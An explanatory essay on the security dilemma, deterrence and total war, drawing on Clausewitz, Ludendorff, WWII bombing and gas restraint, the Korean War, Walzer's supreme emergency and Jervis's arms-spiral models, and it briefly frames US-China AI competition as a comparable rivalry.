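# Total War, Paranoid Deterrence and the Fear of Destruction Between States, and Whether AI Competition Could Follow the Same Pattern

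## States, survival and deterrence

Governments often arm because they fear one another. Suppose two neighbouring governments each suspect that the other may attack, though neither wants a war. The first buys tanks and missiles to hold its border. The second cannot confirm what these weapons are for, so it buys more of its own, which the first takes as evidence that it was right to worry. Both governments have done what seemed prudent, and both now have more to fear than before. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes for its own safety make others less safe.

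Most such rivalries are expensive but don't lead to war. Some do, and the worst of these wars are total wars, in which each side mobilizes its whole society and treats the enemy's whole society as a target. Analysts have long asked when this kind of fear leads to war and what reduces it, first about armies and then about nuclear weapons. Some worry most that governments will misread each other, and others that a government will look weak to a rival that really is hostile. The same question now comes up about artificial intelligence, because the United States and China are competing to build systems that match or exceed people at most tasks, and either government might come to see the other's lead as a threat to its survival.

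### Why states provide for their own safety

States have no authority above them that can enforce their agreements in the way that courts, backed by police, can enforce contracts between firms. A government that signs a treaty and then secretly rearms may lose allies and trade, but nobody has both the duty and the means to make it comply, and if it attacks, help may reach the victim too late. Political scientists call this condition anarchy, a term that here does not imply disorder. Waltz (1988), in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, defines it as "the absence of a central monopoly of legitimate force".

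Kenneth Waltz was the leading figure of neorealism, a school that explains what states do more by the international system than by the character of their rulers. In this view, even states that want only to survive will look out for dangers, arm and form alliances, and so alarm one another. Too little power may invite an attack, and too much may prompt others to arm or combine. A sensible government therefore wants an appropriate amount, but its rivals have their own views of how much that is.

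Waltz accepts that anarchy cannot explain why a particular war broke out in a particular year, because anarchy is constant while wars come and go. It explains why war keeps recurring among states with very different governments, economies and beliefs. The atomic bomb did not end anarchy. In a later essay, Waltz called nuclear weaponry perhaps the greatest change within the international system in all of history, but he wrote that it changed only how some states provide for their security, and that they still had to provide for it themselves.

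### Capability and intention

A government with no protector has to estimate what its rivals will do. It can count much of what a rival owns, since satellites can photograph missile silos and shipyards, but it is harder to learn how the rival intends to use it. The political scientist Sebastian Rosato explains why in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (International Security, 2015). Only a handful of people know a state's plans for using force, and they keep them secret. They also have motives to mislead. An aggressor may act peacefully to lull its victim, and a peaceful state may act aggressively to scare off attackers. Plans also change with a new leader, a new technology or a shift in alliances, so even a correct reading of a rival's intentions today is a poor guide to the next decade, when its missiles will probably still be in place.

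Rosato also rejects indirect ways of judging a state's intentions. A democratic constitution proves little, because elected leaders control secret information and can steer a reluctant public. Great powers rarely make deep arms cuts, since these would leave them exposed. Buying only defensive weapons would be a helpful signal if states could tell them apart from offensive ones, but the delegates to the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not. Rosato concludes that intense competition between Washington and Beijing is virtually inevitable if China completes its rise.

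That last step is too strong, because uncertainty comes in degrees. A government that cannot be sure of peace can take some precautions and keep watching, without planning as though war were certain. In *Correspondence*, Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) disagreed with Rosato about whether great powers can discern each other's intentions. The usual argument that they sometimes can rests on costly signals. Any government can make a friendly speech, whatever it is planning, so the speech is no evidence of its intentions. But a state that means to attack would give up a lot by withdrawing an army from a foreign war or scrapping weapons unilaterally, so these actions give observers some evidence of what it intends.

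In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), Yarhi-Milo studied whether leaders attend to such evidence, using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on three cases: American views of the Soviet Union under President Carter, the same under President Reagan in his second term, and British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War. She examined which signs people relied on, not whether they read the rival correctly. Intelligence agencies gave priority to weapons inventories, which they have the staff and habits to track. Political leaders relied on their own theories about the adversary and on vivid impressions, especially from meeting its leaders in person, and sometimes ignored costly signals altogether.

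The common claim that states judge rivals by capability therefore describes the agencies better than the presidents and prime ministers they report to. Leaders' personal impressions can help or hurt. A leader who comes to trust a counterpart in person may relax even though the missile count hasn't changed, while one already convinced of the other side's hostility may dismiss a real arms cut as a trick.

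### Four meanings of "existential threat"

Governments describe many dangers as existential. The phrase means a danger to survival, but it leaves open whose survival, and four different things may be at stake:

- The end of the population. The people of a country, or a large part of them, die. Nothing reverses this.
- The end of the state. Its institutions dissolve or another state absorbs its territory, though most of its people may live on.
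- The end of its independence. The country keeps its flag, its civil service and perhaps even its rulers, while a foreign power makes the decisions that matter.
- The end of its government. The rulers lose office, and possibly their lives, and the country carries on under somebody else.

A state's survival is hard to separate from its independence. Kucherenko (2023), in *Existential Threat as a Casus Belli*, adopts political scientist Tanisha Fazal's definition that a state dies when it formally loses the power to make foreign policy to another state, so a formal loss of independence counts as the state's death. Such deaths are often temporary. Of the 50 dead states on Fazal's list, Kucherenko counts 30 that exist again today. Poland, for example, disappeared in the partition of 1795 and was restored after the First World War.

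Kucherenko concludes that "existential threat" means nothing when applied to states, that it mainly serves to hurry them into war, and that people should drop it and ask which groups stand to gain or lose. The warning about rhetoric is fair, because both sides in the war in Ukraine have said that they are averting an existential threat. But Poland's return in 1918 came too late to help a Pole born in 1800, and the argument does not apply to the first of the four meanings, because people who have died cannot come back. It seems better to say which of the four is in danger than to give up the term.

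*Making sense of survival*, an article on neorealist theory, finds that neorealists assume survival is the primary goal of states but use several different interpretations of survival as if they were one. The article proposes looking at what governing elites fear losing, namely the stability of their regime and the territory of the state. Public debate can be similarly imprecise. Michael (2017), in *Who Really Dictates What an Existential Threat Is?*, describes a tendency in Israel for security threats to become "strategic" threats and then "existential" ones.

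North Korea's rulers treat a danger to themselves as a danger to everyone. Davenport's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (2022) reports that a law passed in September 2022 reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the leader, Kim Jong Un, and says a nuclear strike shall follow "automatically and immediately" if a hostile attack endangers his command and control. *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists five conditions under which the law allows nuclear use. They include an attack on the leadership, even a non-nuclear one, and a catastrophic crisis for the existence of the state and the safety of the people. The law allows the same response to both, although the second danger is vastly larger. A nuclear strike in response to an attack on the leadership would very likely cause such a catastrophe, because the United States and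 South Korea have promised an "overwhelming and decisive response" to any nuclear attack.

The automatic-strike clause can also be read more cynically, as a way to protect the leader. A ruler who fears assassination has good reason to announce that the missiles will be launched even if he is killed, whatever he privately believes about the nation's fate, because the threat may deter assassins. Davenport reads the clause partly this way. On either reading, the people's survival now depends on the leader's. The state has since strengthened this link. A constitutional revision of March 2026 lets Kim delegate nuclear use to a command body, according to Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, although the automatic clause itself remains in ordinary law. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s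 Strategic Posture* describes Kim's aim as binding the nuclear programme to the country's existence as a sovereign nation.

### Deterrence: threats, credibility and assurance

The North Korean clause is an attempt at deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect failure or unacceptable punishment. In deterrence by denial, the defender shows that it can hold its ground, so that the attacker would spend lives and money without getting what it came for. Fortifying a border is mostly this kind. In deterrence by punishment, the defender concedes that the attack might succeed locally but threatens to inflict harm that outweighs the gains, through sanctions, air strikes or, at the extreme, the destruction of the attacker's cities. A nuclear missile aimed at a distant capital is an example. Most states that have the means for both combine them.

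A threat works only if the adversary believes it. *Grand strategy* (McCallion, 2025), an explainer from a think tank that wants fewer American commitments abroad, describes a threat as credible when the adversary perceives both the capability and the will to carry it out. Will is harder to show than capability when the threat is nuclear and the adversary can reply in kind, because carrying out the threat would ruin the government that made it.

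McCallion complains that hawkish politicians tend to focus on capability and will and forget the other half of deterrence, which the economist Thomas Schelling called assurance. A person who says "one more step and I'll shoot" must also be understood to mean that they won't shoot if the other person stops. Without that assurance, the other person gains nothing by stopping and may see a better chance in lunging for the gun. Between states, assurance is the adversary's belief that it won't be punished if it holds back.

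Suppose a state is deciding whether to attack. Let *p* be its estimate of the chance of success, *G* the value of success, *C* the losses it expects from fighting and retaliation, and *R* the value of the situation it expects if it does not attack. Attacking looks better than waiting when *pG* − *C* > *R*. Denial lowers *p*, punishment raises *C*, and assurance raises *R*. If *p* is one half, *G* is 100 and *C* is 80, an attack is worth −30, and a government that expects peace if it waits (*R* = 0) will wait. If the same government becomes convinced that waiting means invasion or overthrow, *R* might fall to −60. An attack is still worth −30, but that is now better than waiting. To deter it by punishment alone, the defender would have to raise *C* above 110, and rulers who expect to die either way may be impossible to deter by punishment.

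Leaders do make the comparison in this sum, although no cabinet calculates it and choices for war usually emerge over months or years of argument. *What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018), a RAND Corporation study for the US Army, examined 39 cases since 1945 in which the United States tried to protect other countries from attack, four of them at length. Attackers often acted because every other course looked worse to them. The study's summary rates opportunism as less common than desperation over threats to security or status, but a few pages later it says that the two cause deterrence to fail about equally often. In either case, fear accounts for a large share of the failures.

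The same study does not support relying on reassurance alone. Mazarr and colleagues found no case in which deterrence failed when the United States had been entirely clear about its interests and intent, and they warn that half-hearted commitments invite misjudgement. They advise being "firm but flexible", making clear threats while leaving the opponent a way out. As with all research on deterrence, the evidence is limited because when no attack comes, it is hard to tell whether the threat prevented one or nobody was planning one. The evidence also concerns the protection of allies, and a state's will to fight for an ally is easier to doubt than its will to defend its own territory.

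### First and second strikes

Nuclear weapons also make the order of attack matter, because the side that strikes first may destroy the weapons the other would use to retaliate. A first strike is an attack that opens a nuclear war, usually aimed at the enemy's forces to weaken its retaliation. A second strike is retaliation by the state that was attacked.

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union both eventually acquired it, after which neither could disarm the other with a surprise attack.

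Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Without it, each government has a reason to strike first, and a further reason because it knows its rival is thinking the same. In North Korea's law, the automatic strike is a plan for retaliation after the leader has lost control, but Davenport notes that other clauses allow nuclear use when an attack is merely "judged to be on the horizon".

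### Justified, exaggerated and mistaken fear

Pyongyang's fear has some basis. The United States and South Korea have rehearsed strikes on the North Korean leadership in joint exercises. Bulin links the 2026 revision to events earlier that year, when American forces seized the president of Venezuela and Israel, with American support, killed Iran's supreme leader. South Koreans have grounds for fear as well. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, estimates that the North has roughly 60 to 100 nuclear weapons and argues that a force that began as a means of regime survival has become one for coercion and regional war.

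In other rivalries, a government mistakes a real but limited danger for a threat to its survival, or fears an attack that its neighbour is not planning. Historians can sometimes establish which it was decades later, when both sides' archives are open, but officials have to act on what they believe at the time. A government that wrongly expects an attack will mobilise its army in the same way as one that rightly expects it, and the neighbour will see the same troops arriving at the border.

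## Total war and the limits that survive it

A government that goes to war out of fear still has to decide how much force to use, whom to use it on and when to stop. Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who fought against Napoleon and died in 1831, gave the classic reason for expecting it to use more and more. War, according to Clausewitz, in *On War*, is like a wrestling match on a vast scale, in which each side uses violence to make the other submit. He described three "reciprocal actions" that push such a contest towards extremes:

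- Force answers force. If one side uses everything it has, whatever the bloodshed, and the other holds back, the ruthless side gains the upper hand. Neither can safely be the more moderate.
- Each side fears defeat until it has disarmed the other. An enemy that still has an army may recover and win, so even a state that wants only safety has to aim at leaving its opponent helpless.
- Each side matches the other's effort. It estimates the enemy's means, which it can roughly count, and the enemy's will, which it has to guess, and then tries to exceed both. The enemy does the same.

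Clausewitz did not think that real wars go this far. The argument assumes a war that comes out of nowhere, consists of a single blow and settles everything for good. Real opponents know something about each other beforehand, so each can judge how hard the other is likely to fight. They can't use all their strength at once, because populations, fortresses and allies come into play slowly. People are also reluctant to make a supreme effort while they still have a later chance. Losers often regard defeat as temporary and expect politics to repair it. As the pressure to escalate eases, the war's political purpose again determines its scale, and a government that wants one border province will usually commit less to getting it than to avoiding conquest.

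The same reciprocity can also reduce the effort on both sides, since a side that holds back, even from weakness, gives its enemy a reason to hold back too. Suppose each side sets its effort at *k* times what it last saw from its enemy. If *k* is 1.2, an effort of 100 grows to about 620 in ten rounds, and if *k* is 0.8, it shrinks to about 11. Both sides can only adjust like this if there are later rounds. Nuclear missiles bring war closer to the single blow that Clausewitz thought unrealistic, which is one reason striking first can look attractive.

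### Ludendorff's total war

Erich Ludendorff, the general who in effect directed Germany's war effort from 1916 to 1918, wanted politics to stop restraining war. His book *Der totale Krieg* came out in 1935, and an English digest followed a year later. "All the theories of Clausewitz must be thrown overboard," Ludendorff wrote in *The "Total" War*. Clausewitz had treated war as a tool of policy, so modest political aims called for a modest war. Ludendorff saw war as a people's struggle to preserve itself, and concluded that politics should serve war even in peacetime by preparing the economy and, above all, the nation's morale.

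He reached this view through a false account of 1918, in which Germany lost because Jews, the Catholic Church and socialists had destroyed the people's unity behind the army. General Sir Herbert Lawrence, a former chief of staff of the British army in France, replied in the digest's foreword that the army's defeat came first and caused the collapse of morale. The order matters because, if civilians lose wars, it makes sense to police one's own civilians and attack the enemy's.

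Honig's *The Idea of Total War* quotes Ludendorff's statement that total war is aimed directly at peoples as well as at armies, and calls the resulting strategy genocidal. Honig argues that Ludendorff did not want violence for its own sake and still saw war as serving a political purpose, the survival of the nation. But Ludendorff believed that nations live at each other's expense, and for someone who believes that, even a defensive purpose can justify extermination.

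Hitler's government shared much of this thinking but hesitated to apply it at home. On 18 February 1943, after the defeat at Stalingrad, the propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels asked a hand-picked audience in Berlin whether it wanted total war, and the audience shouted yes. Local party officials reported that the wider public felt differently. The leadership feared unrest and again put off full mobilisation.

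### Absolute war, total war and zero-constraint conflict

Writers often conflate four concepts. *Absolute war* is Clausewitz's thought experiment about the war that the reciprocal actions he described would produce if nothing interfered. Nobody has fought one. In a *total war*, a state mobilizes its whole society and treats the enemy's whole society as a target. In a war for *unlimited aims*, a state sets out to overthrow the enemy's government or abolish the enemy state. Such a war need not be total. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 to remove Saddam Hussein, but it used a professional army, and most Americans carried on as normal. In a *zero-constraint conflict*, neither side expects any limit on aims, weapons or targets to hold.

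Whether a conflict has any limits left depends on what the two sides believe about each other. A government that thinks its enemy will spare prisoners has a reason to do the same. It loses that reason once it thinks the enemy will kill them anyway.

The Second World War in Europe was total, and the Allies fought it for unlimited aims, but some limits held. The war between Germany and the Soviet Union came closest to having no limits. Honig writes that on 30 March 1941 Hitler told some 200 generals to expect a war of annihilation and to forget any comradeship with enemy soldiers. Roughly three million Soviet prisoners of war died in German captivity, yet even in this war neither army regularly used poison gas.

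### The bombing of cities, 1940 to 1945

In *Nuclear deterrence or nuclear collapse?*, Lewis-Jones argues that total wars escalate easily and doubts that the taboo on nuclear weapons would survive the pressure for victory in a war between great powers. He points out that the United States used the atomic bomb as soon as it had one. The bombing of cities is the best historical support for his view, because Britain and Germany both wanted to limit it in 1939 and no limit remained by 1945.

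*Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994), by the political scientist Jeffrey Legro, traces how restraint on bombing cities first broke down between Britain and Germany. At the start of the war, the two governments agreed not to bomb undefended civilians and cities. Germany bombed Warsaw in September 1939 and Rotterdam on 14 May 1940, though historians dispute whether these counted as defended cities. British bombers hit the German town of Mönchengladbach on the night of 11 May 1940, possibly by accident, and on 15 May London approved a bombing offensive against Germany. Hitler reportedly assumed that somebody had lost his head under the strain of the battle for France, and Germany did not respond with similar raids.

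On 24 August, twelve German bombers looking for aircraft factories and oil refineries east of London overshot and hit the capital. Hitler had forbidden attacks on London, and he sent the crews to the infantry as punishment. Churchill sent about 100 bombers to Berlin. From 7 September, the German air force bombed London and other British cities for eight months and killed more than 40,000 people.

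British bombers, which flew mostly at night, could rarely find anything smaller than a city. In August 1941 the Butt Report, an official study of photographs taken on raids, found that only about one in three crews who claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it. On 14 February 1942 the Air Ministry ordered Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. American commanders in the Pacific made a similar change in March 1945, when, disappointed with high-altitude attacks on Japanese factories, they began burning cities from low altitude at night.

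| Date | City | Approximate deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August 1940 | London (by mistake) | 4 |
| 14 November 1940 | Coventry | 570 |
| 30 May 1942 | Cologne | 480 |
| 24 July to 3 August 1943 | Hamburg | 37,000 |
| 13 to 15 February 1945 | Dresden | 25,000 |
| 9 March 1945 | Tokyo | 80,000 to 100,000 |
| 6 August 1945 | Hiroshima | 70,000 to 140,000 |
| 9 August 1945 | Nagasaki | 40,000 to 70,000 |

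Retaliation explains part of this. Britain bombed Berlin in response to bombs on London, and Germany's long attack on London was partly a response to that. The Past's *War Classics* column gives reprisal as the first justification for the mass bombing of German cities. But Germany had not retaliated for the British raids of May 1940, and in July, weeks before any bombs fell on London, Churchill was already asking for the ability to bomb Berlin by 1 September. Japan could not bomb American cities in 1945, so the attack on Tokyo was not part of an exchange of raids.

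Technology limited what crews could hit and how many people a raid could kill, but it left the choice of targets open. The Royal Air Force and the Luftwaffe had chosen their aircraft to suit different beliefs about bombing. Hugh Trenchard, who led the Royal Air Force through the 1920s, said that bombing's effect on morale was twenty times its material effect. The Luftwaffe saw its main job as helping the army. It required even its heavy bombers to be able to dive, which made them worse at long-range bombing.

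Fear of defeat was strongest in the summer of 1940, after France had fallen. On 8 July Churchill wrote that he could see no way through without a devastating bomber attack on Germany. Legro notes that Churchill had long doubted the value of such attacks and came to support them when Britain had few other ways of hitting back. But fear of defeat cannot explain the later raids. Every raid in the table that killed more than a thousand people took place in or after July 1943, and the side that carried it out expected to win. By then the Allied governments wanted to end the war sooner and lose fewer of their own soldiers. They also had thousands of bombers and had grown used to using them.

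### Why gas stayed off the battlefield

Legro compares city bombing with two other methods that governments had condemned between the wars, submarine attacks on merchant ships and poison gas. In 1939 Britain and Germany wanted limits on all three, although they thought all three militarily useful. The limit on submarine attacks collapsed within weeks and the limit on bombing within a year, but the limit on gas lasted the whole war. The same enemies were fighting the same war in all three cases, so the size of the stakes cannot explain why only the limit on gas lasted.

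His explanation is military culture, meaning a service's beliefs about the right way to fight. Accidents happened with all three weapons. Services that believed in a weapon treated accidents as a reason to escalate, while services that disliked it explained them away.

The submarine cases show how a navy's culture could itself cause an accident. On 3 September 1939 the German submarine U-30 sank the British liner *Athenia*, killing 112 people. The evening was clear and the captain had orders to spare passenger ships, but his service had trained him to attack trade and never to miss a chance. In December the British submarine *Salmon* met the German liner *Bremen*. British submariners had trained to fight warships, and the captain surfaced and ordered the liner to stop for a search, as the law required. A German aircraft then chased him off. He could lawfully have sunk the *Bremen* because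 it was carrying troops.

Both sides had many opportunities to escalate the use of gas. Polish defenders used mustard gas at a bridge in 1939, but the German command decided that Poland's leaders had not ordered it. In the summer of 1941, German units reported five Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard burns, but their superiors conceded at most that a single gas bomb might have fallen. In December 1943, German bombs hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard bombs in the Italian port of Bari. The gas drifted over the harbour and the town, and the Allies tried to hide what had happened. Officers on both sides also had practical reasons for disliking gas. It slowed the rapid advances that German doctrine relied on. British army officers resented the civilian chemists who came with it, and the RAF preferred to fill its bombers with explosives and incendiaries.

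By Legro's count, culture correctly predicts all seven situations he studied, while the common theory that armies always press for more force gets three right. Seven situations from one war are a small sample, and fear of retaliation also explains much of the evidence. In 1945, German commanders moved their gas stocks away from the advancing Allies to avoid giving them a pretext to use gas, which suggests they feared retaliation. Japan used gas against China, which had little means of retaliating in kind. The Nazi state murdered enormous numbers of Jews and other prisoners with gas in its camps, so moral scruple does not explain its restraint on the battlefield.

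The threat of retaliation probably did more than culture to keep gas out of deliberate plans, while culture did more to stop accidents from starting a gas war. Neither fully explains why Germany did not use gas in April 1945. The German state was about to disappear and its leaders had little left to lose from retaliation, yet it still had large stocks of gas. Legro cites the historian Frederic Brown's suggestion that Hitler may have ordered gas attacks at the end and that his officers did not carry them out.

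### The limits kept in Korea

Some limits held in the Korean War even though the American aim grew. After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, American senators spoke only of driving the invaders back to the old dividing line, the 38th parallel. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) describes how this aim changed. After a landing at Inchon in September broke the North Korean army, American troops crossed the parallel to unify the country by force. Secretary of State Dean Acheson later told the Senate that unification had never been a military objective and that the troops had only gone to "round up" the aggressors. China sent in an army that drove the American troops back, and the United States returned to something like its original aim. The fighting stopped in 1953 near the 38th parallel.

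Both sides limited the means they used in ways the other could see. The United States did not use nuclear weapons, although neither China nor North Korea had any. President Truman refused to bomb air bases in China, and in April 1951 he dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who had publicly called for a wider war. The Soviet Union sent pilots but disguised them as Chinese or North Korean, and American officials who knew kept quiet. Communist aircraft rarely attacked the ports and airfields in South Korea and Japan that the American effort depended on. These limits did little to protect Korean civilians. American bombers destroyed most of the North's towns, and the war may have killed two million civilians or more.

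The limits observed in the Korean War are weaker evidence than restraint in the use of gas against the claim that a fight for survival removes all limits. The two Korean governments were fighting for their existence, but neither had nuclear weapons or could reach its enemy's main ally. The United States and the Soviet Union could have widened the war, but neither faced destruction unless it chose to widen it.

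### Supreme emergency

In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted that a man with his back to the wall would use any weapon he had, whatever he had promised. The political philosopher Michael Walzer replies that people often accept danger, even death, rather than kill the innocent, and that we expect this of them. He adds that governments say their backs are to the wall whenever they are losing, and that losing can mean anything from giving up a little territory to the murder of millions.

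Walzer allows one exception, which he calls a supreme emergency, after a phrase of Churchill's. A state may deliberately attack civilians if the danger is imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind", and no other way of fighting will avert it. He thinks Nazi conquest was such a danger, and that Britain was therefore justified in bombing German cities from 1940 until 1942. By then the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war and Germany had begun to lose battles, so the exception lapsed. Of the four things that "existential threat" can mean, Walzer's test plainly covers the end of a population but not the end of a government.

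The main objection is that there is nearly always another way to fight. Bellamy (2004), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, points out that Walzer treats Britain's lack of alternatives in 1940 as a thought experiment. Britain had the help of the Commonwealth, and it could have used its bombers against Germany's invasion preparations or in the war at sea. The timing also weakens Walzer's argument, because it excuses city bombing in the years when crews could hardly find their targets and the bombing could do least to prevent a defeat. Bellamy also objects that Walzer first grounds the protection of civilians in rights everyone has, and then lets the survival of a community override them. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends the exception as narrow and consistent with the value Walzer places on political communities.

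Even when an exception is narrow, frightened governments decide whether it applies. Churchill already spoke of a supreme emergency in the quiet first winter of the war, when he wanted to mine neutral Norway's waters to stop ore shipments to Germany. Walzer, who is more sympathetic to Churchill than most critics are, says that no such emergency existed yet. Britain laid the mines on 8 April 1940, and Germany invaded Norway the next day.

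*Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* discusses whether an enemy could also invoke the exception. Walzer means it for states fighting a just war, but most governments at war believe their cause is just. If two governments each conclude that the other threatens their people with destruction, each can excuse itself from the rules and expect the other to do the same, which leaves them in a conflict without constraints.

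### Did demanding unconditional surrender prolong the war?

President Roosevelt announced in January 1943 that the Allies would accept only unconditional surrender from Germany, Italy and Japan. Critics said that this policy gave the losing side no assurances and therefore no reason to stop fighting, and that it helped Goebbels tell Germans that the Allies meant to destroy them. Paul Kecskemeti, an analyst whose criticisms Walzer discusses, also objected that the policy would have required the Allies to reject even a revolutionary German government that had overthrown Hitler.

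The demand for unconditional surrender also reassured Stalin and the Western leaders, who distrusted each other, that neither side would make a separate peace with Germany. A complete surrender would make it harder for German generals to claim, as Ludendorff had after the First World War, that civilians had betrayed an undefeated army. Walzer thinks the policy was right for Nazi Germany, partly because it was less sweeping than it sounds. The Allies meant to remove the government, try its leaders and occupy the country for a time, and Churchill said publicly that the German nation would continue to exist.

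The demand for unconditional surrender probably did little to prolong the war in Germany. Hitler showed no interest in terms the Allies could have accepted, and the officers who tried to kill him in July 1944 went ahead despite the demand. Some of them were ready to surrender unconditionally. Honig notes that when Berlin fell, millions of Germans could still have fought, yet no popular uprising followed. Germans did care how they would be treated after surrender. In the last weeks, many German soldiers fled west to surrender to the Americans and British because they feared Soviet captivity more.

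Critics of the demand for unconditional surrender have a better case over Japan. On 10 August 1945, after two atomic bombs and a Soviet attack, the Japanese government offered to surrender if the emperor kept his position. The Allied reply placed him under the authority of an Allied commander but did not abolish the throne, and Japan accepted on 14 August. An earlier promise about the emperor might have brought the surrender forward. But as late as 9 August, three of the six men on Japan's supreme war council also wanted Japan to limit or prevent an occupation, disarm its own forces and try its own war criminals. The Allies would have refused these terms. Historians still disagree about whether the demand delayed the end of the war.

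## How defensive measures come to look like threats

Governments can frighten one another long before a war begins, often with measures they regard as purely defensive. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He saw it as a very old problem that arises wherever groups live side by side with no authority above them, and he considered the nuclear rivalry of 1950 its most extreme form.

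The British historian Herbert Butterfield developed a very similar idea at about the same time, but he traced the problem to a failure of imagination, in which people who know they mean no harm can't feel the force of somebody else's fear of them. Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, contrast this with Herz's view that the fear comes from the way groups live together. According to *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*, an article about Herz, Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders overcoming their mutual suspicion, and Herz disagreed. Empathy would help with the problem Butterfield described, but a leader who fully understands a neighbour's fear still doesn't know what the neighbour's next government will want.

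### One round of a spiral

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis turned these ideas into a theory of when the danger is large and when it is small. He uses the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War as an example. Britain depended on imports and had an empire to defend, so it needed a navy that could keep the sea lanes open. Any navy strong enough for that could also stop other countries' trade and cut off their colonies. Germans knew that in a quarrel Britain could seize their trade and colonies.

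From 1898 Germany built a large battle fleet, and British leaders concluded that it could only be meant for attacking Britain. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king that if the German fleet became superior, the German army could conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any closer to Berlin. In 1909 the British government decided to build eight more large warships. Germans who wanted a bigger fleet could then cite the British programme as a reason to keep building.

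Jervis calls the British view half correct. Germany did intend its fleet as a weapon against Britain, but the British often overlooked how much their own fleet already threatened Germany.

A mistaken inference also helps keep a spiral going. A government that knows its own weapons are defensive tends to assume that its rival knows this too, and so to conclude that the rival would object only if it had aggressive plans. In 1949 Senator Tom Connally suggested to Secretary of State Dean Acheson that the new NATO treaty need worry only countries planning aggression, just as a law against burglary worries only burglars. Acheson agreed. By this reasoning, a Soviet protest against the treaty was a sign of guilt, and an American who accepted this logic would become more suspicious of the Soviet Union with each complaint.

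### How much trust restraint requires

Jervis uses Rousseau's story of the stag hunt to explain the underlying problem. Hunters who work together can catch a stag and eat well. If one of them runs after a rabbit, he gets a small meal and the others get nothing. Everybody prefers the stag, but a hunter who doubts his companions will take the rabbit.

Suppose two governments must each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to arm or show restraint. The table shows how one government values each outcome, and the other values its own outcomes the same way.

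| | The rival restrains itself | The rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| This government restrains itself | 4 | 0 |
| This government arms | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival restrains itself. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint makes sense only if 4*p* is at least 2 + *p*, so *p* must be at least 2/3. A government that puts the chance at 60% will arm, even though its preferred outcome is that neither side does.

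If a new weapon makes it possible to destroy an unarmed country, the worst outcome falls from 0 to −6 and the other three stay the same. Restraint is now worth 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 6, and the value of *p* needed to justify it rises to 8/9. A government that is 80% sure its rival will show restraint would have restrained itself before but will now arm, even though nobody's intentions have changed.

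Being sure that the rival is peaceful may not be enough either, because a peaceful rival can also arm out of fear. A government might be 95% sure its rival is peaceful, but think that even a peaceful rival has a one in ten chance of arming. If a hostile rival would always arm, the chance that the rival holds back is 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%. This is just under the threshold of 8/9, so the government arms. Its rival can make the same calculation, so two peaceful governments may both arm even though each is nearly certain that the other is peaceful.

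Officials sometimes set out their choices this way. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if only it built a line there, and would be much worse off if only Russia did. If both built, they would have spent a lot of money for nothing. The memorandum recommended building and never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

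The model exaggerates the danger for states that would survive being cheated, because they can watch what a rival does and respond later. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was safe enough behind the sea to take a relaxed view of most trouble on the Continent. Austria had strong neighbours on several sides and feared that foreign revolutions would spread, so it claimed a right to interfere in other countries' politics. American officials later disagreed in a similar way about the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, catastrophe was "all but certain".

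This also suggests that two sides can reduce the danger even if neither becomes more trustworthy. Inspections give warning of cheating, and splitting a large agreement into small steps limits what either side can lose at each one.

### Offence, defence and telling them apart

In Jervis's theory, the severity of the security dilemma depends largely on whether offence or defence has the advantage and whether observers can tell offensive weapons and plans from defensive ones. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its land than to defend one's own.

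The balance between offence and defence affects arms races through cost. In the 1970s an anti-tank missile cost about $20,000 and a tank about half a million, so a defender could buy 25 missiles for the price of one tank. If the missiles worked well, a country that feared invasion could cheaply offset its neighbour's new tanks, and the neighbour would have little reason to fear the missiles. The 1973 Arab-Israeli war at first seemed to show that they did, but later studies cast doubt on this. In a crisis, an advantage for the attacker also gives both sides a reason to move first.

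Delegates to the disarmament conferences between the world wars found it difficult to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, but most accepted that heavy tanks and heavy mobile guns were especially useful for an attack because they could break through fortifications. Fortifications cannot invade anybody, but they can stop a country's allies from coming to its aid. Germany's foreign minister said in 1936 that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of central Europe would see that France could no longer help them. Missile defences can also seem threatening. Booth and Wheeler describe how the George W. Bush administration justified an American missile shield as protection against Iran and North Korea. Critics abroad pointed out that the United States might first destroy most of a country's missiles and then use the shield to stop the few that remained.

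Jervis combines the two variables into four possible situations:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Observers cannot tell the two apart | The most dangerous case. States that want only safety buy an aggressor's weapons and have reasons to strike first. | The dilemma remains, but is milder. States can often be safe with moderate forces. |
| Observers can tell the two apart | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but an aggressor may succeed. | The safest case. Peaceful states buy defences, and an aggressor's purchases give warning. |

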